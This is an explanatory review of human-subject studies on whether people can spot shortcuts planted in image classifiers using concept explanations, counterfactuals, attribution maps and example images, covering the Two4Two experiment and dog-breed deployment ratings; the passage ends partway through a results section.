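# Can people find a planted shortcut in an image classifier using concept explanations? The human-subject studies

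## Shortcuts in image classifiers and the explanations meant to reveal them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog" or "cat", or "fracture" or "no fracture". Developers train the network on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing rules for it. The network can therefore come to rely on any cue that separates the classes in those images. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one species. Papers also use the terms spurious correlation, spurious signal, bias and Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was following the facial expressions of the people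 who asked them.

Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining what a classifier responds to, and they often recommend these techniques for finding shortcuts. A smaller group of experiments has tested whether people can find shortcuts with them. The experimenters train a classifier to rely on a cue they chose, give participants some form of explanation, and record whether the participants find the cue.

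### The hip-fracture classifier

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip radiographs from a New York hospital system. On an ordinary test set, the model reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a random image with a fracture scores higher than a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models built on the same image features could also identify the scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether the scan order was marked as a priority (0.79).

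The team then rebuilt the test set. For each of its 207 fracture images, they picked the non-fracture image with the most similar patient and hospital records, and they repeated this with more variables each time. Matching on age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables such as department, scanner and order priority lowered it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which showed that the model had been predicting fractures from the circumstances under which patients get X-rayed.

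Later papers simplify this result. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that relied on the scanner type. That is plausible, since the scanner accounted for more of the variation between the radiographs than anything else. But the original experiment balanced the hospital variables together and never the scanner alone, so it shows only that the model relied on the variables as a group. Such reliance is not inevitable. Another group's fracture model, trained on Australian data with a step that first cropped the image to the hip joint, kept its AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, though with fewer variables to match on.

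The ordinary test did not reveal the problem because its radiographs came from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as typical. Networks tend to rely on simple cues when several are available, and validation and test images often contain the same misleading correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model is applied to data without that correlation.

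*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a synthetic dataset of ten kinds of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. A cue, which can be a coloured patch, a background or a tint, matches the class at a set rate of up to 95%. One test split keeps that rate, and the other assigns the cue at random, so that it matches 10% of the time. At the 95% rate, a classifier that used only the patch would get about 95% of the first split right and about 10% of the second.

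A randomised split is easy to make when the researcher controls the cue. The hip-fracture team had to reconstruct one from databases, and their method could only test variables that somebody had recorded. Explanations are attractive because they might expose cues that nobody recorded.

### Planted shortcuts and answer keys

Researchers cannot easily check whether explanations expose shortcuts in models trained on ordinary data, because they don't know what those models depend on. If a radiologist studies an explanation and concludes that a fracture model depends on bone density, nobody can tell whether the radiologist is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data, because they then know which cue the model had the opportunity to learn.

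*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A model may not use a correlation planted in its training data. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and varied how often the caption agreed with the picture. Tests on images without captions suggested that, for cabs, the networks relied on the picture more than on the caption at every setting, even when the caption was always right. A study that scored participants for finding "the caption" in that case would have marked a wrong answer as correct.

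Careful studies establish an answer key, a list of the cues the model really uses, by experimenting on the trained model. Kim and colleagues removed the cue and measured the model's accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed to the class the cue marked. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used computer-generated animals to change one property at a time and measure how the prediction changed.

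A planted cue has to be one that a person could overlook, but cues in artificial images are often too obvious. Sixt and colleagues object to an earlier dataset that pasted segmented objects onto unrelated textures, such as dogs onto bamboo forests, because participants can easily guess from such pictures that the background matters. Researchers also have to judge whether a cue is illegitimate, which depends on the task. The survey's running example is a classifier that uses the background to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Water is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird by its features, but relevant evidence if the task is to classify by habitat. Adebayo and colleagues likewise leave this judgment to domain expertise.

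### What participants receive

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are the most familiar form of help. They are image overlays that mark how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Another kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution, so that the values assigned to the pixels add up to the score. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier for smiling faces whose training images carried a bolder watermark when the person smiled. On many pictures, the overlay highlights the watermark in the corner. However, an overlay marks only a location, so it can't show whether the classifier used an object's colour or its shape. It also covers one image at a time, so the viewer has to go through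 many images, some of which will not contain the cue.

Concept explanations are stated in terms of properties that people have words or pictures for, such as stripes or a hospital tag. The best-known method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced. It measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies. Take a fracture classifier and the concept "hospital tag":

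1. The user collects a set of images that show hospital tags, and a set of random images.
2. Both sets go through the network, and the user records the activations at one chosen layer, that is, the numbers that the neurons of that layer output for each image.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the tag images, is the concept activation vector *v*.
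4. For each image *x* of the class "fracture", the method computes the sensitivity S(*x*) = ∇h(f(*x*)) · *v*. Here f(*x*) stands for the image's activations at the layer, h for the part of the network that turns those activations into the fracture score, and ∇h for the direction in which the score rises fastest. S is the derivative of the score along *v*. If it is positive, a small step towards "hospital tag" raises the fracture score.
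5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two neurons, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one radiograph is (0.8, −0.3). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is positive, so this radiograph counts toward the TCAV score. If 70 of 100 fracture images have positive sensitivities, the score is 0.70. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a barely positive image counts as much as a strongly positive one, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that the tag accounts for 70% of the prediction.

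Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and run a t-test on the resulting scores. They accept the concept only if the test rejects a true score of 0.5, which would mean that the step raises the class score for only half the images. In one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to indicate that "arms" mattered to a network's recognition of dumbbells.

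TCAV scores only the concepts for which the user supplies images in step 1. A radiologist who tests fracture lines and bone density will get a score for each, but none for the tag unless they suspect it and test it too.

Discovered concepts are meant to remove that requirement. An algorithm factorises the network's internal activations for many images, approximating them all as weighted sums of a few shared directions. Each direction becomes a concept, which the participant sees as a row of example images with highlights where the direction is strong. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which used automated checks rather than participants, found that such a factorisation regularly contained a direction aligned with the known shortcut when the model was biased, and no such direction when it was not. That is encouraging, but a person still has to work out what a handful of highlighted images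 have in common.

An interpretable-by-design model needs no separate explanation technique, because it computes its prediction from concepts or image parts that a person can inspect. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes the general form as two stages. The first turns the image into a list of concept scores, and the second, typically a sparse linear layer, computes the label from those scores only. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (Post-hoc CBM), the concepts are short texts, roughly 10 to 30 in the paper's experiments. PIP-Net, a prototype model, learns about 100 to 200 concepts from the data and presents each as a set of typical image patches. A shortcut can then appear in the list of concepts. In one of the paper's models, for example, "harbor" and "lake" were among the strongest concepts for waterbirds. Removing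 a concept may not remove all of its information, because the remaining concepts may carry part of it.

A counterfactual image is an image altered to show what would have to change for the model's output to change. If the model classifies a landbird as a waterbird once the grass behind it is changed to water, the viewer can see that the background affects the output. Sixt and colleagues produced their counterfactuals with an invertible network, which converts an image into a list of features *z* and can convert any such list back into an image. The class score is linear in the features, *w* · *z* + *b*, so adding α*w* to *z* raises the score by exactly α(*w* · *w*). Running the network backwards on the new features gives the altered image. Other researchers use counterfactuals to collect corrections from people. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating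 Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees the original and altered images side by side and chooses whether to incorporate or discard the altered one.

Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much each one influenced the model's prediction, or its error, on a given test image. This influence is usually approximated with influence functions. The participant sees the top of the list. If it is mostly tagged radiographs, the participant has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag. The method works best when the test image itself has a tag, and Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing such an image, which again requires someone to have the tag in mind already.

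The last kind of help is barely an explanation. Participants see example images with the model's predictions, or the predictions alone. Sixt and colleagues designed a version that arranges images in a grid sorted by the model's score, from high confidence in one class through uncertainty to high confidence in the other, and participants compare the columns. This is the baseline an explanation must beat. Anyone with access to a model can sort its outputs, so a more elaborate method that helps people no more than the sorted grid is not worth its extra complexity, at least for this purpose.

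### What participants do

Experimenters have turned "finding the shortcut" into several different tasks.

The most direct test is to have people rate features. Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether each of five named image properties was relevant or irrelevant to the system. Success would show that an explanation lets people tell the cues a model uses from those it ignores, but not that they could have thought of the cue themselves, since the question names it.

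Other studies ask participants to look at a model and its explanations and rate how likely they are to recommend it for deployment. Adebayo and colleagues used a five-point scale. If the explanations work, participants should rate models with a shortcut lower than sound ones, which would show that they act on what they have seen. But a participant who gives a high rating may still have found the shortcut. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

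Forward prediction is a more demanding task, in which participants see a new image and say which label the model will give it. Success would show that they understand the model well enough to foresee its mistakes, such as labelling a husky on snow a wolf. Sixt and colleagues regard the task as very challenging and point to participants' low accuracy in an earlier study. Failure is hard to interpret, because participants may have noticed the shortcut and still be unable to work out how it affects the model's label for a particular image.

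Participants have to name the trigger, a planted pattern that pushes the network towards a label the researchers chose whenever it appears in an image. Success would show that the explanation conveys the pattern clearly enough for a person to recognise it.

People can be asked to remove concepts from models that are interpretable by design. Enouen and Galhotra had six users go through the concepts of such models and mark the ones that seemed spurious. The researchers then deleted those concepts and measured accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst, typically pictures in which the shortcut suggests the wrong class. Higher accuracy on this group would show that people can use the concepts they see to repair a model. Because the users were told to select spurious concepts, they knew from the start that there were probably some to find.

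## Rating which features matter: the Two4Two experiment

Sixt and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a classifier's biases better than looking at images next to the classifier's outputs. They built an image generator, Two4Two, that let them control every property of each picture. This meant they could plant more than one shortcut, measure how strongly the trained network relied on each, and then ask people which properties mattered.

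### Two animals made of blocks

Two4Two renders pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each is made of eight blocks, with four in a row forming the spine and two forming a pair of legs at each end. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair can slide along the spine, and its position distinguishes the animals, with the legs pulled in towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and pushed out in a Stretchy.

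A number between 0 and 1 gives the position of the movable legs. At 0.5 they are level with the last block of the spine. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally common, so the legs carry no information about the class. The researchers made the ranges overlap on purpose, because a network that could always work out the class from the legs would be unlikely to learn to use anything else.

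The generator also controls the colour of the animal and of the background (each on a scale from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), the animal's position in the picture, and its posture (bending and three rotation angles). The researchers tied animal colour and block shape to the class and varied the rest at random.

Within the overlap, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so a network that uses colour can correctly classify some images it would otherwise have to guess at. This colour difference gradually disappears away from the overlap.

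Block shape adds no information about the animal once leg position is known. Peekies with clearly inward legs (0.45 or below) are mostly cubic, and Stretchies with clearly outward legs (0.55 or above) are mostly round, but between 0.45 and 0.55 every shape is equally likely. Someone who could see only the blocks' shape would guess the animal fairly well, but shape is informative only where the legs already determine the animal.

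Both properties are shortcuts, because a Stretchy doesn't need to have red or round blocks. The shape pattern appears in most of the pictures, whereas the colour pattern is strongest in a window covering 4% of the leg scale. Colour is therefore more useful to the network but harder for a person to spot.

Invented animals also avoid the unequal prior knowledge that participants can bring to photographs. *Two4Two*, an earlier paper about the generator (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), mentions an experiment with natural images in which some participants reasoned about specific horse-riding equipment, evidently drawing on knowledge that others lacked. Nobody has prior opinions about Peekies, and people can learn to recognise them within a few minutes.

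### Building the answer key

The researchers still had to find out which of these properties the trained network used. They changed one property of an animal, had the generator redraw the picture with everything else the same, and compared the network's scores for the two pictures. The score, called a logit, is a single number. Its sign determines the label, and its distance from zero indicates how certain the network is.

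Over many such pairs, they calculated three quantities for each property. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the label changed. The median logit change is the typical size of the shift in score, regardless of direction. R² measures how well a fitted straight line predicts the shift in score from the shift in the property, from 1 for a perfect prediction to 0 if the line doesn't help at all.

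| Property | Tied to the class? | Labels flipped | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | defines it | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | yes, with extra information | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | yes, without extra information | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | no | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | no | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | no | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

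The legs have the largest effect, as they should, and colour comes second. Changing the background flips the label almost as often as changing the shape does (2.64% against 3.92%), and the flip rates for bending and rotation are even closer to that of shape. Bending or rotating the animal also changes the logit more, on average, than changing its blocks from cubes to spheres. The flip rates and logit changes alone don't justify calling shape relevant and bending irrelevant.

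R² separates background from block shape because it accounts for direction. Changing the background raises the score for some images and lowers it for others, with no pattern, while making the blocks rounder tends to move the score towards the same class. Sixt and colleagues found the same difference inside the network. A new background moves the internal feature vector about as far as a new block shape does (60 units against 67), but only movement along the classifier's weight vector affects the score. Background changes move the feature vector at an average angle of 89.7 degrees to the weight vector, nearly perpendicular, so they have almost no consistent effect on the score. The angle is 79.9 degrees for the legs, 85.3 for colour and 88.5 for shape.

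The answer key therefore lists legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Direction is a sensible criterion for a study of shortcuts, since a shortcut pushes the network towards a particular class. But a straight-line fit would miss a property that raised the score at medium values and lowered it at both extremes. Participants were also asked only how relevant a property is "for the system", with no mention of direction, so someone who reasonably called the background relevant because it occasionally changes a prediction would be marked wrong.

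### The three displays

Each participant saw one of three displays, all explaining the same invertible network, which had a test accuracy of 96.7%. Every display contained 50 images in ten rows of five, so that all participants had the same amount to look at.

The baseline display uses only the network's outputs. The researchers took 50 images from the validation set (images held back from training) and sorted them by the network's score into five columns, each covering 20% of the score values. They labelled the outer columns "very certain" for one animal or the other, the next ones "certain", and the middle one "unsure". To judge whether colour matters, a participant can check whether the animals at one end are bluer than those at the other. The researchers chose ten rows, down from thirty in an earlier version by Schuessler and colleagues, because their pilot studies had shown that participants'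 attention is limited.

Each row of the counterfactual display shows one animal changing gradually from left to right. The network makes each image by adding α*w* to a starting image's features *z* and then running backwards. Adding α*w* raises the score *w* · *z* + *b* by α(*w* · *w*), so an image reaches its column's target score *t* when α = (*t* − current score) / (*w* · *w*).

For example, if a network has only two features, with *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = 0 (invented numbers), an image with features (1, −3) has a score of 2 − 3 = −1. The score must rise by 5 to reach 4. Since *w* · *w* = 4 + 1 = 5, α is 1, and the new features are (3, −2), which give a score of 6 − 2 = 4. The participant sees only the resulting pictures, not the starting image. If the legs slide outwards along a row while the body becomes redder, the participant can conclude that the network uses both leg position and body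 colour.

Many other counterfactual methods need a separate image generator, which may introduce changes unrelated to the classifier. An invertible network avoids this because its backward computation is the exact inverse of its forward one. The network learns to separate the classes and model what the images look like at the same time, and the second goal keeps the generated pictures realistic.

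The concept display follows a method by Zhang and co-authors (2021) that discovers concepts automatically. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. The researchers recorded the network's activations at layer 342, about halfway through the 641 layers that feed the classifier. At this layer the network represents an image as a grid of 8 × 8 cells.
2. They factorised these activations into ten components, each a candidate concept. The original method allows only non-negative numbers. This network also produces negative activations, so they used ordinary matrix factorisation instead.
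3. They calculated how strongly each component correlated with the score and kept the five highest. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34.
4. They displayed each of the five concepts in two consecutive rows of example images, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

Arranging the examples in "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" columns would have made the display resemble the other two. The researchers decided against it because the correlations were so weak that a "more Peeky" column would have contained some Stretchies, and vice versa.

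### Participants and procedure

The design went through more than ten pilot studies. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies, and had to be fluent in English and hold an academic degree. They watched three short videos, on the animals, machine learning and the display they would use, and answered comprehension questions after each. The videos used idealised examples with different biases from those in the study. Participants then rated five properties as relevant or irrelevant: the legs' position, the animal's colour, the background, rotation or bending, and the shape of the blocks. They also wrote a short justification for each answer. They earned £11.45 an hour on average, including a bonus of £0.40 for every correct answer.

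Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any data, which keeps researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they like best. They ran two studies, and the first used only the sorted grid. If everybody had found both biases with the grid, no explanation could have improved on it. The registered hypothesis was that at least one of the biases, colour or shape, would be harder to find than the legs.

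The researchers analysed answers from 43 of the 50 people who completed the first study. Of these, 86% recognised the legs as relevant, but only 49% recognised colour (P < 0.0001 in a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same people). Shape was recognised by 74%, which was not significantly lower than for the legs (P = 0.30). The researchers had registered one-sided tests but reported stricter two-sided ones.

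In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 240 participants to three displays, 80 to each. In their registered hypotheses, they expected the counterfactual group to beat the baseline, because the counterfactuals show features changing in isolation. They expected the concept group to do worse than the baseline, because highlighted regions, like attribution maps, only mark a location.

### Results

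The researchers analysed 192 of the 240 responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the first study for comparison.

| Display | Analysed | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid, first study | 43 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 |
| Sorted grid, main study | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
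| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The paper's text gives the concept group's overall score as 31.7%, but the scores for the five properties match 32.2%.

Scores differed among the displays (P < 0.001) in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares several groups without assuming normally distributed scores. The researchers then compared each explanation with the baseline using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The concept group did significantly worse than the baseline (P < 0.001), with a large effect size (r = 0.778). The counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the baseline (P = 0.441, r = 0.091).

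In an analysis they had not registered in advance, the researchers also compared counterfactuals with the baseline for each property, correcting for the number of tests. People with counterfactuals were better at recognising that the legs (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033) mattered, and worse at recognising that the background did not (P = 0.033). The differences for shape and posture were not significant.

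Random guessing would score 50% on average. Because three of the five properties are relevant, always answering "relevant" would score 60%, and always answering "irrelevant" would score 40%. The baseline and counterfactual groups scored well above 60%, while the concept group scored below 40%.

### The poor result for concepts

A score that low means the concept display misled people, since a display that merely failed to help would leave them near chance. Because every question had only two possible answers, the scores also show what people chose. In the concept group, 81% called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, more than for any of the three properties that do matter: legs (46%), colour (32%) and shape (32%).

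Sixt and colleagues attribute the failure to overlapping features. A highlight on the animal's body could refer to its colour, the shape of its blocks or its pose, and participants couldn't tell which. This explains the low scores on colour and shape, but not why four out of five people chose the background. One possible cause is that the highlights come from a coarse 8 × 8 grid and could easily extend past the edge of the animal. One participant complained that every image had at least the entire animal highlighted.

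Uneven exclusions can't explain the result either. Automatic checks first rejected people who withdrew their consent, failed a comprehension test twice, skipped a video or ran out of time. The researchers replaced the 145 people removed from the main study this way. Two annotators then read the written justifications and removed people who had copied and pasted their answers or seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 21 of the 80 people in the concept group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 9 in the baseline group. The annotators' independent judgments agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.643, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

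The imbalance is a concern because the second stage may have removed people whose justifications were confused because the display had confused them. But even if all 21 people removed from the concept group had answered every question correctly, the group's accuracy would be 50%. If the 9 people removed from the baseline group had answered every question wrong, its accuracy would still be about 72%.

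It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this display, because the concepts shown had little to do with the network's output. A correlation of 0.34 means that a concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in the network's score, and a correlation of 0.21 about 4%. Participants had to infer what the network relies on from these concepts, so even a perfectly clear picture of them might have misled them. Better concepts might have helped, but the method may not be able to produce any for this network.

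The choice of an invertible network may have put the concepts at a disadvantage. Counterfactuals use the network's backward computation directly, so an invertible network is ideal for them. The concept method relied on non-negative activations, which this network doesn't have. When a factorisation is non-negative, its components can only add up, so they tend to correspond to parts of an image. Without that constraint, components can also cancel each other out, so one may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

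The researchers designed the dataset to be difficult for existing methods, partly by making features overlap. They argue that overlapping features are common in real images. Race and gender, for example, occupy the same pixels in a photograph of a face. They conclude that a method that performs poorly on Two4Two would probably also perform poorly on natural images with overlapping features. That seems right, but many shortcuts don't overlap with other features. A highlight could single out a hospital tag or a watermark in the corner of an image, and we can't tell from this experiment how the concept display would have done with those.

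Finally, the experiment tested only one concept explanation method. With TCAV, by contrast, the user chooses the concepts, so a participant could have supplied one set of red animals and another of blue ones and received a score for colour, with no highlighted region to interpret. The experiment is strong evidence against this way of showing discovered concepts to people who have never seen them before, but much weaker evidence about concept explanations in general.

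### Counterfactuals against the sorted grid

Counterfactuals scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the sorted grid. But two groups who used the same kind of sorted grid differed by 7.4 points, scoring 73.4% in the first study and 80.8% in the main study. Chance variation between groups of this size could easily hide or produce a gap of 3.7 points. If the people whom the annotators removed had stayed and guessed at random, the counterfactual and baseline groups would both have scored about 77%. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the displays are equally good, but the study doesn't support the claim that counterfactuals are better overall.

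The two groups made different kinds of mistakes, which the overall figure hides. On the three relevant properties, the counterfactual group was right 91% of the time on average and the baseline group 79%. On the two irrelevant ones, the counterfactual group was right 75% of the time and the baseline group 83%. People with counterfactuals found more of the real cues but also raised more false alarms. For someone checking a model for shortcuts, a false alarm may do less harm than a missed cue, because they can test a suspected cue by changing it and looking at the output, while a shortcut that nobody suspects stays in the model. Overall accuracy weights all five properties equally, so it may understate how useful the counterfactuals were. This is an after-the-fact interpretation that the researchers did not set out to test.

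The background accounted for most of the difference in false alarms between the two groups. Only 79% of the counterfactual group correctly judged it irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of the baseline group. In their written answers, 29 participants said they saw no change in the background of the counterfactual images. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of these concluded that the background was relevant. Since 79% of 62 people is 49, only 13 answered wrongly, so these 12 make up nearly all of the errors.

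Sixt and colleagues then checked whether the subtle change that some participants had reported was real. They trained a second network, a small image model called MobileNetV2, to measure the properties of Two4Two images, using a version of the dataset without any biases. Its measurements were almost exact. They applied it to rows of counterfactual images that spanned 99% of the range of scores, and for each property they took the difference between the highest and lowest value in the row. On average, the legs' position changed by 0.662, the block shape by 0.624 and the animal's colour by 0.440. The background changed by 0.045, about 5% of its full range of 0.9 in the dataset. The participants who reported a subtle change had therefore seen a real one, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it about the classifier.

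The researchers conclude that future counterfactual methods should alter only the relevant properties. That would help, but people also seem to have no way of knowing how much visible change indicates real importance. According to the answer key, the network depends much more consistently on colour than on shape. In the counterfactual images, however, shape changed more than colour, and more participants recognised shape as relevant (90.3%) than colour (82.3%). Participants seem to have judged a property by how much it visibly changed, although three relevant properties are too few to establish this.

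The sorted grid has a weakness that the experiment couldn't reveal. It displays validation images, which usually contain the same correlations as the training images. If these did, most of the Peekies at one end of the grid would have had cubic blocks and most of the Stretchies at the other end round ones, even if the network ignored block shape. A participant who called shape relevant on that basis would have been describing the data, though the answer was correct here because the network did use shape. The two irrelevant properties, background and posture, had no connection to the class, so the grid gave participants no strong reason to suspect them. A fairer test would include a property that is correlated with the class but that the network ignores. The sorted grid would probably mislead people about such a property, while a counterfactual should leave it more or less unchanged. Because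 the experiment didn't include one, the baseline group's 93% score on shape may overstate how well the grid shows what a network uses.

### Replication and reuse

In the earlier paper, Schuessler and colleagues reported a study with the same animals but different biases, colour and rotation. Thirty participants looked at a grid of 150 sorted images and rated the plausibility of several hypotheses about the network on a seven-point scale. Of these participants, 83% confirmed that the network used the position of the legs, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. In the later studies, 49% and 59% found the colour bias, so about half of the people who used a sorted grid found it in three separate groups. The datasets and rating scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern is fairly stable.

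All of these studies come from the same small group of researchers. Martin Schuessler, a joint first author of the 2022 paper, later included it in his doctoral thesis, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* (published under the German spelling, Schüßler). The thesis reports the same experiment and does not rerun it. In it, he argues that example images should be the benchmark for any future explanation method, since they can be just as effective overall as more sophisticated methods and are easier to implement.

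As of late 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication or used the same task to test a new explanation method. Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Sixt and colleagues published the images, the model and the survey, and they estimated that repeating their studies would cost about £2,500 and comparing one new method with the baseline £1,400, excluding software. The *two4two Image Dataset Generator* is also publicly available, and its documentation offers a ready-made dataset of 300,000 images.

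The idea of changing images to measure which features matter has spread further than the Two4Two dataset. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced synthetic images of birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. Removing the beak and measuring the effect on the network's output gives an importance value for the beak, which researchers can compare with the importance that an explanation method assigns. They can then score explanations automatically, without asking people what they understood.

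Studies of concept explanations still use participants, but often give them easier tasks. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to look at an image with one highlighted concept and choose the best match among five candidates from the same class. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in a word or two. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether concepts were interpretable after seeing the ten images that activated each concept most strongly. These studies measure whether people can recognise a concept and agree on what it is, which is necessary for a concept to be useful. But Sixt and colleagues had already objected to similar tasks in earlier work because they cannot measure what people have learned about the model. A participant could match every concept correctly without knowing which ones affect the prediction.

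### Nearest neighbours and dog breeds

Example images have also done well in an experiment without a planted shortcut, reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). Participants saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else. Others also got an attribution map, and another group got three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image in the classifier's internal features. The main study had 320 lay participants, who judged images from either ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday categories, or a set of 120 dog breeds. The images included ordinary photographs and adversarial ones, which contain tiny alterations that cause the classifier to get them wrong.

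On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours made the right decision 76.1% of the time. Accuracy was 72.6% with attribution maps from GradCAM, a widely used method, and 72.4% with only the confidence score. The researchers also tested maps that highlight the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier, and people shown these were right 72.1% of the time. GradCAM's maps therefore helped about as much as maps that ignored the classifier. The advantage of nearest neighbours over both kinds of map was statistically significant.

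On dog breeds, the result reversed. Across ordinary and adversarial images together, people shown nearest neighbours were right 57.2% of the time, significantly worse than the 61.7% for people shown only the confidence score. On ordinary photographs alone, nearest neighbours gave the best result of any method, at 82.9%, slightly ahead of the 81.1% the classifier achieved on its own. The lower overall accuracy came from the adversarial images, where the neighbours often belonged to a breed almost identical to the true one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, which most lay people can't tell apart, so they accepted the wrong label because the pictures looked similar.

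Example images leave all the comparison to the viewer, which matters for interpreting the Two4Two result. People can spot a mismatch between a bird and three pictures of a different bird, but not between two breeds they have never learned to tell apart. Two4Two participants had just watched a video about the animals and knew exactly which five properties to compare. The sorted grid may be a weaker baseline when untrained people look at images that take years of training to read, such as radiographs.

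## Judging whether to deploy a model, with and without a warning

Participants in the Two4Two experiment received a list of five properties and only had to say which ones mattered. Someone who reviews a model before a company or a hospital uses it has no such list. They have to decide whether the model is good enough, and a shortcut is only one of many things that could be wrong with it. Two experiments, published in 2020 and 2022, asked participants to make this kind of decision by saying whether they would recommend a model. Three of the four researchers worked on both. The 2020 experiment tested attribution maps. The 2022 experiment added other kinds of explanation, a group that saw no explanation, and a warning about possible shortcuts for some participants.

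### Dog breeds with fixed backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell ten dog breeds apart, using 400 photographs of each. For one network, they replaced the background of every training picture with a scene reserved for the dog's breed. Every beagle stood in a canyon, every Great Pyrenees in snow and every Yorkshire terrier in front of bamboo. The network could then identify the breed from the scenery.

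The participants also judged networks with other defects. One had its final layer reset to random weights, and another had learned from random labels. The researchers also showed participants the normal network's output on breeds it had never seen. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, describes the same experiment and lists two more networks. One had its whole top half reset, and the other was trained on pictures of which only 75% had a planted background. The published plots of the ratings omit both networks, which is unfortunate because a cue that appears in only some of the pictures is more realistic.

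The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. One screen showed photographs of dogs from four breeds, each with the model's label and an attribution map. Participants read that the map marks the parts of the image the model relied on. They then answered "do you think this specific model is ready to be sold to customers?" on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

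Each person answered 21 of these questions, one for each combination of seven networks and three kinds of map, plus a repeated question to check attention. Gradient is the simplest kind of attribution map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image, often an all-black one, to the real image.

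The table gives the median rating for the normal network and the network with planted backgrounds, with the mean in brackets. The accuracy figures come from the thesis.

| Network | Test accuracy | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.0% | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Planted backgrounds | 99.1% | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

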